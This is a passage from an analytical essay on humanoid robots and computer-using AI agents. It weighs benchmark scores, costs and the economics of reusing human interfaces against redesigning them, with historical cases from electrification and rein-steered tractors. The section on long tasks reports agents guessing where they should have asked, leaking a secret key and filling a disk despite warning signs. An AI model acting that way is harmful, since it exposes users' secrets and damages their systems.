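A wide wheeled base partly avoids the danger of falling because it does not need to balance. A photograph in BMW's account shows an employee moving a component together with AEON, which has wheels. Reflex, a two-metre robot from a Brooklyn company of the same name, also has a wheeled pedestal instead of legs. Brooks expects that within fifteen years most humanoids will have wheels for feet, one to three arms and often simple grippers or suction cups for hands, though people will still call them humanoids. Such robots would need ramps and level floors,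 which suit people as well, but they could not use a ladder or an ordinary staircase. Hindustan Times notes that a machine strong enough for heavy labour probably endangers people nearby even if it cannot fall over.

### How many there are, and what they cost

Companies are buying humanoids quickly, but few are for work of this kind. Research firms count them differently, and their totals vary. Counterpoint Research expected global shipments to exceed 22,000 in the first half of 2026 (聯合新聞網, *2026年上半年全球人形機器人出貨量將超過2.2萬台*), while IDC's first-half count was nearly 25,000 (聯合新聞網, *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台*). The newest count, also from Counterpoint, is more than 16,000 for the third quarter (IT之家, *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台*, 2026).

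| Count | Period | Humanoid robots shipped |
|---|---|---|
| China, City News Service | 2025 | about 18,000 |
| World, IDC | first half of 2026 | nearly 25,000 |
| World, Counterpoint | first half of 2026 | over 22,000 |
| World, Counterpoint | first nine months of 2026 | over 38,000 |
| World, Counterpoint | all of 2026, forecast | over 50,000 |
| China, City News Service | all of 2026, forecast | 62,500 |

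The Chinese forecast is larger than Counterpoint's forecast for the whole world, so the two cannot cover the same machines. Both forecasts show growth, and Counterpoint's would be a 210% increase on 2025, which implies about 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports that five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. Counterpoint's counts of humanoids for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 total about 54,000, or around 1% of that stock, and most of them are not in factories. More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research, according to Counterpoint figures cited by Hindustan Times. IT之家 reports that theme parks, shops and reception desks drove the growth in the third quarter, while the use of humanoids in factories and warehouses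 was still at the proof-of-concept stage.

There are even fewer American humanoids. Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış* breaks down IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 by maker. Chinese companies made more than 95% of the robots. Leju, which supplies ZhaoFeng, shipped about 460. Figure, the source of the evidence from Spartanburg and the 30 homes, shipped only a few dozen.

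Prices have fallen fast. According to IDC, the average humanoid sold for about $29,600 in the first half of 2026, down from $37,000. The average price at Unitree, one of the largest Chinese makers, fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan to 166,400 yuan. For the home, 1X advertises NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month. These averages mix research and entertainment robots with those meant for factories, and they leave out the training, maintenance and supervision that a working robot needs. The price of a Kuavo, for example, does not include ZhaoFeng's 15,000 practice grasps. If robot prices keep falling while such preparation stays expensive, its cost will decide whether an owner puts a humanoid into an existing workshop. Counterpoint expects clearer growth in logistics, consumer electronics and car supply chains in the first half of 2027.

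## Software agents on screens built for people

Touch and balance limit humanoid robots, but a computer-using agent needs neither. A click has the same effect whether a person or a program makes it, so an agent can use ordinary software that no one has adapted for it. For software, the first step of the argument depends on whether agents can find the right things to click, keep doing so for the length of a real job, and do it at a cost owners will accept.

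### How the loop works and what it costs

A computer-using agent looks at the screen, acts, and looks again. To enter a supplier's invoice in an accounting program, for example, it clicks to open a form, checks the next screenshot to see whether the right one opened, and then types the supplier's name. OpenAI sells a model for this job, GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October 2026. Its example of high-volume work for the model is reading invoices and entering them in accounting software, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

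AI companies charge by the token, a small chunk of text or image data that a model reads or writes. One screenshot uses thousands of tokens, and the model needs a new one whenever the display changes, so the cost of a task depends heavily on the number of screens involved. An agent may need four screenshots to find one line in a four-page list of orders. The model usually rereads some earlier steps too, so the cost of a long task can grow faster than the number of screens.

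The pauses between an agent's actions also add up. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) tested agents with a three-second pause after every action. Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model from Anthropic, took about 190 actions per task when it looked at the screen after each one, so the pauses alone took more than nine minutes per task.

Agents can look at the screen less often by sending several actions at once. When XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, allowed this, Opus 4.8 needed only about 103 rounds per task, but the cost per task barely fell, from about $76 to $72. Sending actions together is also risky, because if the first click opens the wrong menu, the later clicks may land on the wrong buttons.

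### Short tasks

The best-known test of these agents is OSWorld, which gives them a real desktop with programs such as the LibreOffice office suite, the image editor GIMP and the Chrome browser. A typical task takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. In March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, compared with a human baseline of 72.4%. The people who set that baseline failed more than a quarter of the tasks, so clerks would probably score higher in programs they use every day.

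Scores have continued to rise. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the OSWorld team's own table, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026, using only the screen. The best system on the full table reached 90.2%, but that table also allows agents with extra help, such as a text description of the buttons on the screen.

A final score only records whether the finished file or setting was right, not where the agent went wrong. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) therefore graded agents on more than 2,800 subgoals in over 300 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Some models clicked in the wrong place, and others took actions that didn't advance the subgoal. Even so, agents now do short office tasks through ordinary screens about as well as the people in the baseline did, which is strong evidence for the first step on tasks of that length.

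### Long tasks

Most office tasks take longer than two minutes, and the 108 tasks in XLANG Lab's newer test, OSWorld 2.0, take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit a travel expense claim. It reads the company's guide, collects receipts and charges from an email account and a bank, finds the employee's details in an earlier report, and fills in the claim on an old reimbursement website. A new email may arrive and change the claim while the agent works, and the agent should ask the user before submitting if the evidence is inconsistent.

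Tasks average about 27 checkpoints, and the test produces two scores. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent meets, while full completion is the share of tasks in which it meets every checkpoint. Epoch AI charts full completion. Steel, which keeps a separate table of published results, ranks systems by partial score because that score separates them better. An employer would probably care more about full completion, since an accounts office would send back an expense claim with one receipt missing, even though the claim might earn most of the partial credit.

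When the test came out in June 2026, the best system fully completed 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. Scores have risen quickly since then:

| Model | Who ran or listed it | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | XLANG Lab | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
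| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, listed by Steel | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, listed by Steel | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% |

The highest full-completion score in late November 2026, 44.3%, comes from *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard page by Snorkel AI, which helped build the test. The page lists Claude Opus 5 twice with the same settings, at 44.3% and 31.4%, without an explanation for the difference. Steel identifies the lower result as Snorkel's own run. The tasks and grading in XLANG Lab's test also changed between its June and August releases, which might explain part of the gap. Anthropic says it ran Fable 5.1 on modified tasks with modified grading, so the 41.7% is not strictly comparable either.

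OpenAI reports that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but Steel notes that this is a partial-credit score on only the tasks that run offline. Newsbricks' *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra With 50% Lower API Pricing* reports 53.8% for GPT-6.1 Terra on a newer version, OSWorld 2.1, but it's unclear whether that figure includes partial credit or counts only full completion. Even by the highest comparable figure, the best agents complete fewer than half of the long tasks.

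Agents do worse on longer tasks. In XLANG Lab's June results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. According to XLANG Lab, the agents usually carried out individual actions such as clicks well, but they forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, and often didn't check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes.

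Some of those mistakes would cause trouble outside the task. One agent published a software project as instructed but included a file containing a secret access key. Another noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and filled the disk. A manager judging whether the work was acceptable would have to count such side effects as well as the unfinished tasks.

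Failed attempts also raise the cost of each finished task. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 a task but completed only a fifth of its tasks, so each finished task cost about $350. Simular, the start-up whose chief executive argues for screen agents, reports that its own agent costs $15.70 a task and fully completes 28.25% of them, or about $56 per finished task. Simular helped to write the benchmark and ran this test itself, so the sixfold fall is only a rough guide to how fast costs are dropping.

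While agents leave this many tasks unfinished, the organizations using them need someone to find the missing receipt or the wrong total, and that person will usually look on the same screen the agent used. The agents' unreliability is therefore one reason to keep both the clerk and the screen. That reason will weaken as full-completion scores rise.

Agents do not always use the screen, even on a test of screen use. An agent can type commands into a terminal or change a file with a few lines of code. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and APIs, while Opus 4.7 spent 37% on those methods and 37% on the screen. GPT-5.5 did well where the data had a clear structure, but worse when a condition appeared only in the program's visible interface. Some newer systems deliberately combine both approaches. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes one that clicks through programs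 and runs text commands on the same computer.

### Screens against text commands

It's hard to say whether agents work better through screens or text commands, because most tests of the two use different tasks. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave both kinds of agent the same 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, with the same starting files and the same automatic grader. (Its lead author is not the Zhou of the Andreessen Horowitz essay.) The screen agents could only look at screenshots, click, drag, scroll and type. The command-line agents could only use ready-made text commands, which the open project CLI-Anything had written for each program. Neither could take shortcuts such as editing the finished file directly.

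The best screen agent, running on GPT-5.4, fully completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent completed 48.2%, although it ran on a stronger model, GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 completed only 24.3% with text commands. Anthropic's models also did about twice as well on the screen as with text commands. The command-line agent was faster, taking about three minutes a task compared with seven and a half for the screen agent.

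The main problem with the text commands was that many were missing. Zhou and colleagues found that the commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the grader's checks. They traced 93.8% of 80 failed command-line attempts to commands that were missing or didn't work as described. One task was to add four chapter labels to a recording in Audacity, a sound editor. The screen agents did this through the menus, but the available commands did not reliably save the labels.

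Commands worked better when the result had a simple structure. One task asked for a four-page diagram of a computer system, with named pages, labelled boxes and connecting lines. The command-line agents created each part directly, but the screen agents had to draw the diagram piece by piece and ran out of steps before finishing.

The researchers then had GPT-5.5 write the missing commands until they covered every check. The command-line agent's success rate on the tasks rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, ten points above the best screen agent, and its average time fell to less than three minutes. The 69.3% is an upper bound, because the repairs used the grader's requirements, and commands written without them would probably miss more of what a task needs. Even with the repaired commands, the command-line agent completed only 35.3% of web tasks, against 88.2% for the best screen agent, and 41.7% of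 spreadsheet tasks, against 61.1%.

Programs today therefore seem to offer more of their functions on the screen than through commands. Developers have to put nearly everything on the screen because their human customers have no other way to reach it, while the people who write commands can stop after the most common jobs. This supports the first step of the argument more strongly than the second, that reuse stays cheaper than rebuilding. The screen had the advantage mainly because nobody had written the other commands yet, and in this experiment an AI model wrote them.

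The choice of programs may have understated the screen's advantage. Zhou and colleagues used only programs for which CLI-Anything already had commands, and most of these are open-source, so anyone can read and change their code. A company that depends on a closed program from an outside supplier would find it harder to add missing commands.

### One office task, done both ways

Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* describes a much smaller experiment that shows where the extra cost of using screens comes from. Reflex makes tools for building companies' internal web programs, and the latest version automatically creates an API for each program. The company therefore profits if screens look expensive, but it has published its code and data so that others can repeat the test.

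Reflex gave two agents, both running Claude Sonnet, the same task in a shop's admin panel with 900 customers, 600 orders and 324 product reviews. Each had to find the customer named Smith with the most orders, accept all of that customer's pending reviews and mark their latest pending order as delivered. One agent clicked through the panel in a web browser, and the other called the functions that the panel's buttons trigger.

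The API agent finished in eight calls with the same six-sentence instruction. The screen agent accepted only one of the customer's four pending reviews because it never scrolled down to the other three. The API agent could not make that mistake, because the program returned the full list.

Reflex then wrote the screen agent a 14-step guide that named the menus, tabs and fields to use. With the guide, the agent completed the task in an average of 53 steps and 17 minutes and read about 551,000 tokens. The API agent took 20 seconds and read about 12,000 tokens. It also behaved the same way every time, while the screen agent's runs took from about 12 to 21 minutes.

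The evidence is thin, since Reflex ran the screen agent only three times, on one task, in one small program and with one browser tool. Other screen agents might not need the guide. In a larger trial by Zhou and colleagues, step-by-step instructions raised the success rate on 176 tasks only from 59.7% to 60.2%, though they made the work about a fifth faster. The saving on a single task is also small. At the $1 per million input tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Terra, 551,000 tokens would cost 55 cents and 12,000 about one cent, so whether an API is worth building depends on how often the task comes up.

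XLANG Lab's results suggest that better models can complete the same tasks in fewer steps. On the same screens, and with one action at a time, Claude Opus 4.7 took about 318 steps, while the newer Opus 4.8 took 190. This is evidence against Reflex's argument that better models will not close the gap because they will make each step cheaper, but the interface will still determine the number of steps. However, Opus 4.8 cost about twice as much per task, so Reflex may still be right about the cost for some time.

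The difference in speed also affects whether people could take the work back. Reflex did not time a person, but somebody who knew the panel could probably have finished in a few minutes, well ahead of the screen agent. On longer jobs agents may already be faster. OpenAI reports that Astra takes about 40 minutes a task on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, while the median time for a person on the full test is 1.6 hours. At that ratio a company might need two or three clerks to replace each agent. An API agent that finishes a task in 20 seconds does in an hour what would take a clerk days, if the clerk needs several minutes for each task. A company that moved its work from screens to APIs and then let the volume grow could fail the condition of pace, even if it kept every screen.

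### Programs with no other way in

Reflex itself recommends screen agents for programs that their users don't control, such as older systems and other companies' online services. An insurer might still run a claims program whose maker has gone out of business. Nobody can safely add an API to it, but an agent can read its windows and click its buttons, as clerks do. Zhou and colleagues' repaired commands wouldn't help there, because writing them requires access to the program's inner workings.

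Many tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take place on websites run by other organisations. In one, the agent fills in a student visa form, and in another it selects a suite on a hotel booking page. The student can't add an API to the visa form, so the agent has to use the page the student would have used. The websites' owners will probably keep these pages while enough visitors are people, but that could change if a proposal such as WebMCP, which would let websites offer commands directly to agents, became common.

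The owners of these sites can also keep agents out. XLANG Lab built its own copies of 31 websites partly because the real ones change their layouts and block automated visitors. People can still use a site that blocks agents, so the work there stays with people regardless of what agents can do.

Companies' internal tools are different because the companies can change them. Reflex estimates that most teams have more than 20 of these tools, and says that most use screen agents for them because writing an API for each one would be a project in itself. That reason will disappear if software can generate the APIs with little work, and Reflex sells software to do this.

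Software makers and AI companies are also training agents to use existing programs. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) announces that OpenAI is working with Ironclad, which makes contract-management software, to turn contract work into training tasks for its agents. Agents trained this way could make it more attractive to keep specialised programs as they are, but a maker willing to help train them could also add commands for agents to its software. Programs that nobody can change are less likely to get such commands, until their owners replace them with new ones that probably come with an API.

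## When it pays to redesign instead of reuse

An insurer whose claims program no longer has a maker can only keep using the program's screens. Most owners can instead pay once for something that suits machines better, such as an API for an office program or a new layout for a warehouse. So the second step of the argument, that reuse stays cheaper than rebuilding, holds only where the savings from a redesign would not cover its cost.

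### The break-even rule

Redesign pays when its one-off cost is less than the saving per task multiplied by the number of tasks:

K < s × N

- K is the extra one-off cost of the redesign, including planning, construction, equipment, testing and the output the owner loses while work stops.
- s is the cost of a task with the existing interface minus its cost after the redesign, counting wages, energy, computing, delays and mistakes.
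- N is the number of tasks the new system will do before the owner replaces it or the work ends.

The redesign cost K depends heavily on timing. To switch to a robot layout, the owner of a working warehouse has to tear out good shelves and stop shipping for a while. Someone building a new warehouse has to buy shelves and floors anyway, so K is only the extra cost of the robot layout, which may be zero or negative.

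People's tools can stay in use even when a special machine is much faster, if N, the number of times the task is repeated, is small. ZhaoFeng's bearing plant accepts slow humanoids partly because smaller factories often switch products, so a fixed robot arm would be set up for only a short run. N is even smaller in homes. A household that loads a dishwasher once a day does so 3,650 times in ten years, while BMW's welding fixture at Spartanburg, at its planned cycle of 84 seconds, would take as many loads in about nine ten-hour shifts. In an article for UnHerd, the journalist Key (2026) adds that it would be hard to fit separate ironing, cooking and gardening robots into a home. Kitchens will probably keep handles and worktops for people longer than factories do, partly because people live there.

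### Payback for an office program

The token counts from Reflex's experiment allow a break-even estimate for software. The screen agent read an average of 550,976 tokens and wrote 37,962. At an assumed $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, that comes to about $2.22 per task. The API agent read 12,151 tokens and wrote 934, which would cost about 5 cents. At a saving of about $2.17 per task, an API that cost $5,000 to build would pay for itself after about 2,300 tasks. A shop that did this job ten times every working day would recover the $5,000 in about 11 months, while one that did it once a week would need 44 years.

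The result depends on the assumptions, and this table changes them one at a time:

| Assumption | Saving per task | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $2.17 | 2,300 |
| Token prices fall to a third | $0.72 | 6,900 |
| Discounts cut the screen agent's input bill by 80% | $0.85 | 5,900 |
| An employee paid $30 an hour waits for each result | $10.37 | 480 |
| The API costs $500 to build | $2.17 | 230 |

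The discounts matter because Reflex reports uncached input tokens, which AI companies charge for in full. These companies often charge less for material a model has recently read, and a screen agent keeps rereading its earlier steps. The average is also uncertain, since the screen agent's input ranged from 407,000 to 751,000 tokens over only three runs.

Reuse has one-off costs too. Reflex points out that writing the screen agent's 14-step guide took engineering work that the token counts leave out. If each guide cost $500, a company with ten kinds of task would spend as much on guides as on a $5,000 API that covered all ten. An API may also let the company use a smaller model. Anthropic's Haiku did the task through the API in under 8 seconds but could not run the screen version because it did not reliably produce output in the format the browser tool required.

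Savings spread over many years are worth less than the same amount today. A company that did the task 300 times a year would save about $650 a year, or $6,500 over ten years. If it could earn 8% a year on its money elsewhere, those savings would be worth only about $4,400 today, less than the API's $5,000 cost.

A company that builds an API can keep the screen, so a clerk could still do the job by hand. Reflex's *Vision Agents vs API Calls* describes how the company's software builds the agent's commands and the human screen on the same code, so a change to one also updates the other. Redesign puts the work beyond people's reach only if the owner also drops the old interface or the volume grows beyond what clerks could handle.

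### How quickly a fleet changes

How fast human controls disappear from an industry also depends on how long its machines last, because most owners replace a machine only when it wears out. Suppose every machine in a fleet has human controls today, the fleet stays the same size, and each machine lasts 15 years. If the machines' ages are evenly spread, owners will replace two thirds of them in ten years. If 30% of the new machines lack human controls, 80% of the fleet will still have them by then. If all the new machines lack them, a third of the fleet will still have them.

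After t years, the share of machines that still have controls is 1 − p × t / L, where p is the share of new machines without controls and L is the lifetime of a machine. The formula works until t reaches L, when the last of the original machines has been replaced.

| New machines without human controls | Fleet with controls after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
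| 60% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 100% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

A count of machines may overstate how much of the work people could take back. If each new machine did twice as much work as an old one, the 33% of the fleet with controls would do only 20% of the work. Owners might also scrap old machines early if the new ones were much better, leaving fewer with controls. Retrofits could instead keep machines with controls in use longer. If converting old trucks to drive themselves extended their life from 15 years to 20, half the fleet would still have cabs after ten years, even if every new truck lacked one.

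Programs usually don't last as long as trucks. If a company replaced each of its programs every five years and chose only replacements without a screen, it would have no programs with screens left after five years.

### How better AI changes the calculation

Better AI affects both sides of the rule. More capable robots and agents make reuse cheaper, which shrinks s. An API saves less when a screen agent costs less to run, and the cost of long office tasks already seems to be falling fast.

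AI also shrinks K, because agents can write software and plan layouts. GPT-5.5 wrote the missing text commands in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, and Reflex's software now generates an API from a program's existing code. If the engineering cost of an API fell to zero, a case Reflex considers, redesign would pay from the first task, however small the saving. Reflex's own test still needed extra code to give the agent a tidy set of commands, but only about thirty lines.

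The break-even number of tasks is K, the API's cost, divided by s, the saving per task, so it matters which falls faster. If K fell tenfold from $5,000 and s fell tenfold from $2.17, the API would still need about 2,300 tasks to pay for itself. If s fell tenfold but K fell a hundredfold, it would need only about 230 tasks, and if K merely halved, about 11,500.

K will probably fall faster for software than for buildings, because most of the cost of redesigning software is the work of writing and testing code, which AI models already do well. An agent might plan a new factory floor in an afternoon, but the owner would still have to pay for concrete, machinery and weeks of lost production. *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* (Garg, 2026), written for Siemens Digital Industries Software, presents humanoids and digital twins (detailed computer models of a factory) as a way to modernise existing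 factories without costly upgrades to the buildings. But a digital twin that helps a manager fit a humanoid to an old workbench could also help design a floor with no workbenches.

Cheaper work may also increase N. A company that now checks one order in fifty for errors might check all of them once an agent can do it for a few cents each. With fifty times as many checks, even a small saving on each one could justify building an API.

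### From steam shafts to electric motors

American factories faced a similar choice between reuse and redesign when electricity replaced steam. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a shaft under the ceiling of each floor, and belts ran down from the shaft to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, and that the whole network turned all day even if only one machine was working.

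The first electric motors mostly replaced the steam engine and left everything else unchanged. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old kind of shafts and belts. In the 1890s some factories began dividing their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. Giving each machine its own motor became common only in the late 1910s and the 1920s, and it let owners remove the shafts and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

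According to Devine, electric motors made up less than 5% of the power capacity that drove machinery in 1899, about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Factories first used motors in the 1880s, so motors took more than thirty years to reach half of that capacity. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, looked to this slow start for clues to why computers had also done so little for productivity at first.

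Old equipment was one reason for the delay. According to Devine, few manufacturers would write off working equipment early, while the owner of a new plant could design it around motors from the start. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, likewise attribute much of the slow pace before the 1920s to plants that still worked and were unprofitable to replace. A shoe factory in Maine ran its machines from a shaft until 1962.

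The choice was different for new mills, such as one in Columbia, South Carolina. In 1893 two suppliers offered its owners large motors to turn ordinary shafts. General Electric proposed 17 smaller motors, each driving a group of machines, which would reduce dirt and the risk of fire. The owners chose General Electric, although its bid was the highest.

Manufacturers also misjudged s at first. They expected electricity to save coal, and a typical factory that switched to group motors did use 20 to 25% less. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the coal saving was worth less than 1% of that cost. The larger gain came from rearranging the work. Without the shafts, materials could move through the building in a straight line and overhead cranes could reach every machine. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that many factories had raised output by 20 to 30% or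 more with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works told other engineers that he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power.

Someone who puts humanoids at existing workbenches and compares their hourly cost with wages may be making the same mistake as the owners who looked only at their coal bills. The main saving might come from a layout that nobody has tried yet. Nobody knows whether robots will bring a gain of that size, but owners could not find it by comparing a robot with a worker at the same bench, as most are likely to do.

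The change also needed money and a reason to save labour. David and Wright describe heavy investment in new plants during the 1920s, when many firms moved to single-storey buildings. Hourly industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier, partly because the United States had cut off mass immigration from Europe. For about three decades, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year, but from 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year.

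### Tractors with reins

To win over farmers who were used to horses, several companies kept the old human interface and sold tractors that the driver steered with leather reins. At the end of 1919, American farms had close to a quarter of a million tractors and more than 20 million horses and mules, according to Farm Collector's *Convincing Horse Farmers to Switch to Power Farming*. Commercial Motor's *The Latest Motor Horse* (1913) describes a rein-steered tractor from the Detroit Tractor Company. Pulling the left or right rein turned it, pulling both released the clutch, and a third rein changed gear. The driver sat on the plough or mower behind, and the tractor could pull any standard farm machine.

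The reins kept K low, because a farmer could keep using the implements and skills he already had. General Motors sold its rein-driven Samson Iron Horse for $630 in 1919 and claimed in its brochure that the tractor cost $375.60 a year to run, against $831 for three horses. By those figures, it would have paid for itself in less than a year and a half.

But General Motors ended up with thousands of unsold Iron Horses. Farm Collector's *Birth of the Iron Horse* blames a tractor that tipped over easily, canvas belts that often failed, and a farm depression that began in 1921. Above all, it says, the company had misjudged farmers who liked horses, most of whom still wanted real ones. Later attempts did little better. The Power Horse, which appeared around 1937, was mainly meant to pull horse-drawn implements. Moore estimates in *Eimco tractors could be driven by reins* that its makers built fewer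 than 1,000. By contrast, International Harvester sold more than 134,000 Farmalls between 1924 and 1931. The Farmall had a steering wheel and could plough, cultivate between rows and drive a threshing machine.

This case counts against the second step, since the design that worked with the old equipment lost to one that didn't. It is weak evidence, though, because the Iron Horse was a poor machine that went on sale just before a slump. The reins also would not have let a farmer return to horses once he had sold his team, just as good cabs don't let a mine return to human drivers once it has let them go.

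### How far the history applies

Electrification shows that owners will eventually rebuild if the gain is large enough, but it does not show that they will leave people out of the new design. Devine reports that factories became much cleaner and brighter after the shafts came down, because lights could hang where the belts had been. Owners had good reason to improve conditions because they still needed workers at every machine. The owner of a plant that runs on robots alone would not have that reason.

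The pace may also differ this time. A motor on an old shaft could do little about the friction in the shaft and belts, but a humanoid at an old workbench can get faster each time its maker improves the software. Owners could therefore be content with reuse for longer. On the other hand, engineers in the 1900s had to work out new layouts by trial and error, and toolmakers were slow to redesign their machines for motors. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models. AI might find and test new designs much faster.

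Historians also disagree about what caused the delay. *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies*, a study of electrification in urban transit, printing and paper making, attributes it to the technical difficulty of each application, and finds that adoption was generally rapid once engineers had a solution. If so, old equipment did less to preserve the old layouts than Devine, and David and Wright, suggest, and AI that solves engineering problems quickly could shorten the delay considerably.

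Current forecasts are similarly divided. Key argues that if other kinds of robot prove vastly more efficient than people, the savings will justify a redesign. Dulianinov (2026), in *Humanoid robots won’t be the future*, likewise expects specialised machines to win in factories. Key also cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote in 2023 that AI will bring real growth once robots can work without special arrangements. By 2025 Clark was more cautious about humanoids, after Amazon showed a warehouse system that depended on specialised hardware and a few carefully structured tasks. XMAQUINA, drawing on the history of roads, thinks a redesign would take too long and cost too much.

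In *Are humanoid robots creepy?*, a commentary from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, Cone and McLoughlin (2025) say they think machines that can work in homes and workplaces without a redesign will be very valuable. But they also think new factories designed for automation could limit demand for humanoids. This fits what happened with electricity, when many existing plants kept their shafts for decades while new ones were built without them.

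The decades needed to rebuild old sites may therefore protect human interfaces less than they seem to, because an industry also changes as it adds new plants. Devine reports that the fastest-growing industries of the early twentieth century, such as petroleum refining and electrical equipment, expanded by around 10% a year. At that rate, an industry would be about 2.6 times as large after ten years, and its original plants, even if never altered, would provide only 39% of its output. People might still be able to use those plants to produce as much as the whole industry did at the start, but that would be enough only if customers had not come to depend on the additional output.

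## Software interfaces built for agents

A software company can give agents their own interface to a program and still keep the screen people use, whereas owners of electrified factories took down the old shafts. How useful that screen remains depends partly on how the company connects the agents.

### The case for a separate way in

*Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents struggle with websites because developers designed them for people. An agent that works from screenshots can't see the options in a closed menu. The page's underlying code includes those options, but it may run to more than a million tokens, and a 20-step task could then cost about $40. A site's API is more compact, but it usually doesn't support simple actions such as re-sorting a list of products.

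Researchers have proposed an "agentic web interface", a standard set of actions and page descriptions that would work the same way on every site. They offer principles rather than a finished design. One is that people should stay in charge, for example by pausing an agent midway and changing its instructions. They also suggest a tool that translates each agent action into the matching action on the human page, and back, so the page always shows what the agent has done. But they leave this to each developer, and on a site without it, a person might open the page and find no sign of the agent's work.

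*Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) presents a working system along these lines, called VOIX. It adds two new tags to HTML, the language of web pages. One tag describes an action the agent can take, and the other shares information such as the current list of tasks. Over three days, 16 developers used VOIX to build six small web programs. In a graphic design program, a user could click on a shape and tell the agent to rotate it. VOIX took about one second to rotate a triangle, while Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, took 89 seconds using the ordinary page. The developers had written these programs with VOIX in mind, so the gap might be smaller on other sites.

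VOIX keeps the human page and puts the tags for agents inside it. Schultze and colleagues warn that the page and its tags can stop matching, especially in large, old programs, if a developer adds a button and forgets its tag. A developer could also add an action for the agent and never build the button, which would be worse for people who want to take work back from agents.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, want companies to build programs out of small functions that agents can run without human help or a screen. They expect screens to become "secondary interfaces" for supervision, debugging and exceptions, and they accept that many programs will have to serve both people and agents. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiments.

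If they are right, the screens that survive may do much less than the ones they replace, letting people supervise a system but not operate it. An insurer's screen for claims agents, for example, might list the agents' decisions and have a button for sending one back, but no form for a clerk to work out a payment from scratch.

### Three outcomes for the screen

When a company adds commands for agents, the human screen can end up in one of three positions:

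- shared page: the commands run inside the page that people use, and call the same code as its buttons;
- separate entrance: agents reach the program directly, while people go on using their own screens;
- no screen: a function exists only as a command.

One company can use several of these at once. Many separate interfaces for agents use the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a common format in which programs offer commands to AI agents. WebMCP, despite its similar name, is a different proposal, for commands on a page that people and agents share. Google's guide *When to use WebMCP and MCP* compares MCP to a call centre, which customers can reach from anywhere at any time, and WebMCP to an expert in a shop, who can help only while the customer is there.

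### WebMCP and the shared page

Engineers from Microsoft and Google drafted WebMCP. Walderman, Nolan and colleagues (2025), in *WebMCP API Proposal*, explain it with an example website that lists historical stamps. A person adds a stamp by filling in a form and submitting it. This runs a function called addStamp, which stores the record and refreshes the list on the page. With WebMCP, an agent can add a stamp too:

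1. The user opens the page, and its code registers a tool named "add-stamp", with a description in ordinary language, a list of inputs and a function to run.
2. The browser passes the tool to the user's agent along with the page's address and title, according to Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP and AI agents*.
3. The user asks for a new stamp, and the agent sends its name, description and year.
4. The tool runs addStamp, the same function that the form uses.
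5. The stamp appears on the page, and the agent receives a message confirming it.

A developer can also turn an existing form into a tool by adding a few labels. For a purchase, the tool can open a confirmation box, and the purchase stops if the user cancels. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, reports that OpenAI also checks each call to a site's tools and asks the user to confirm sensitive ones.

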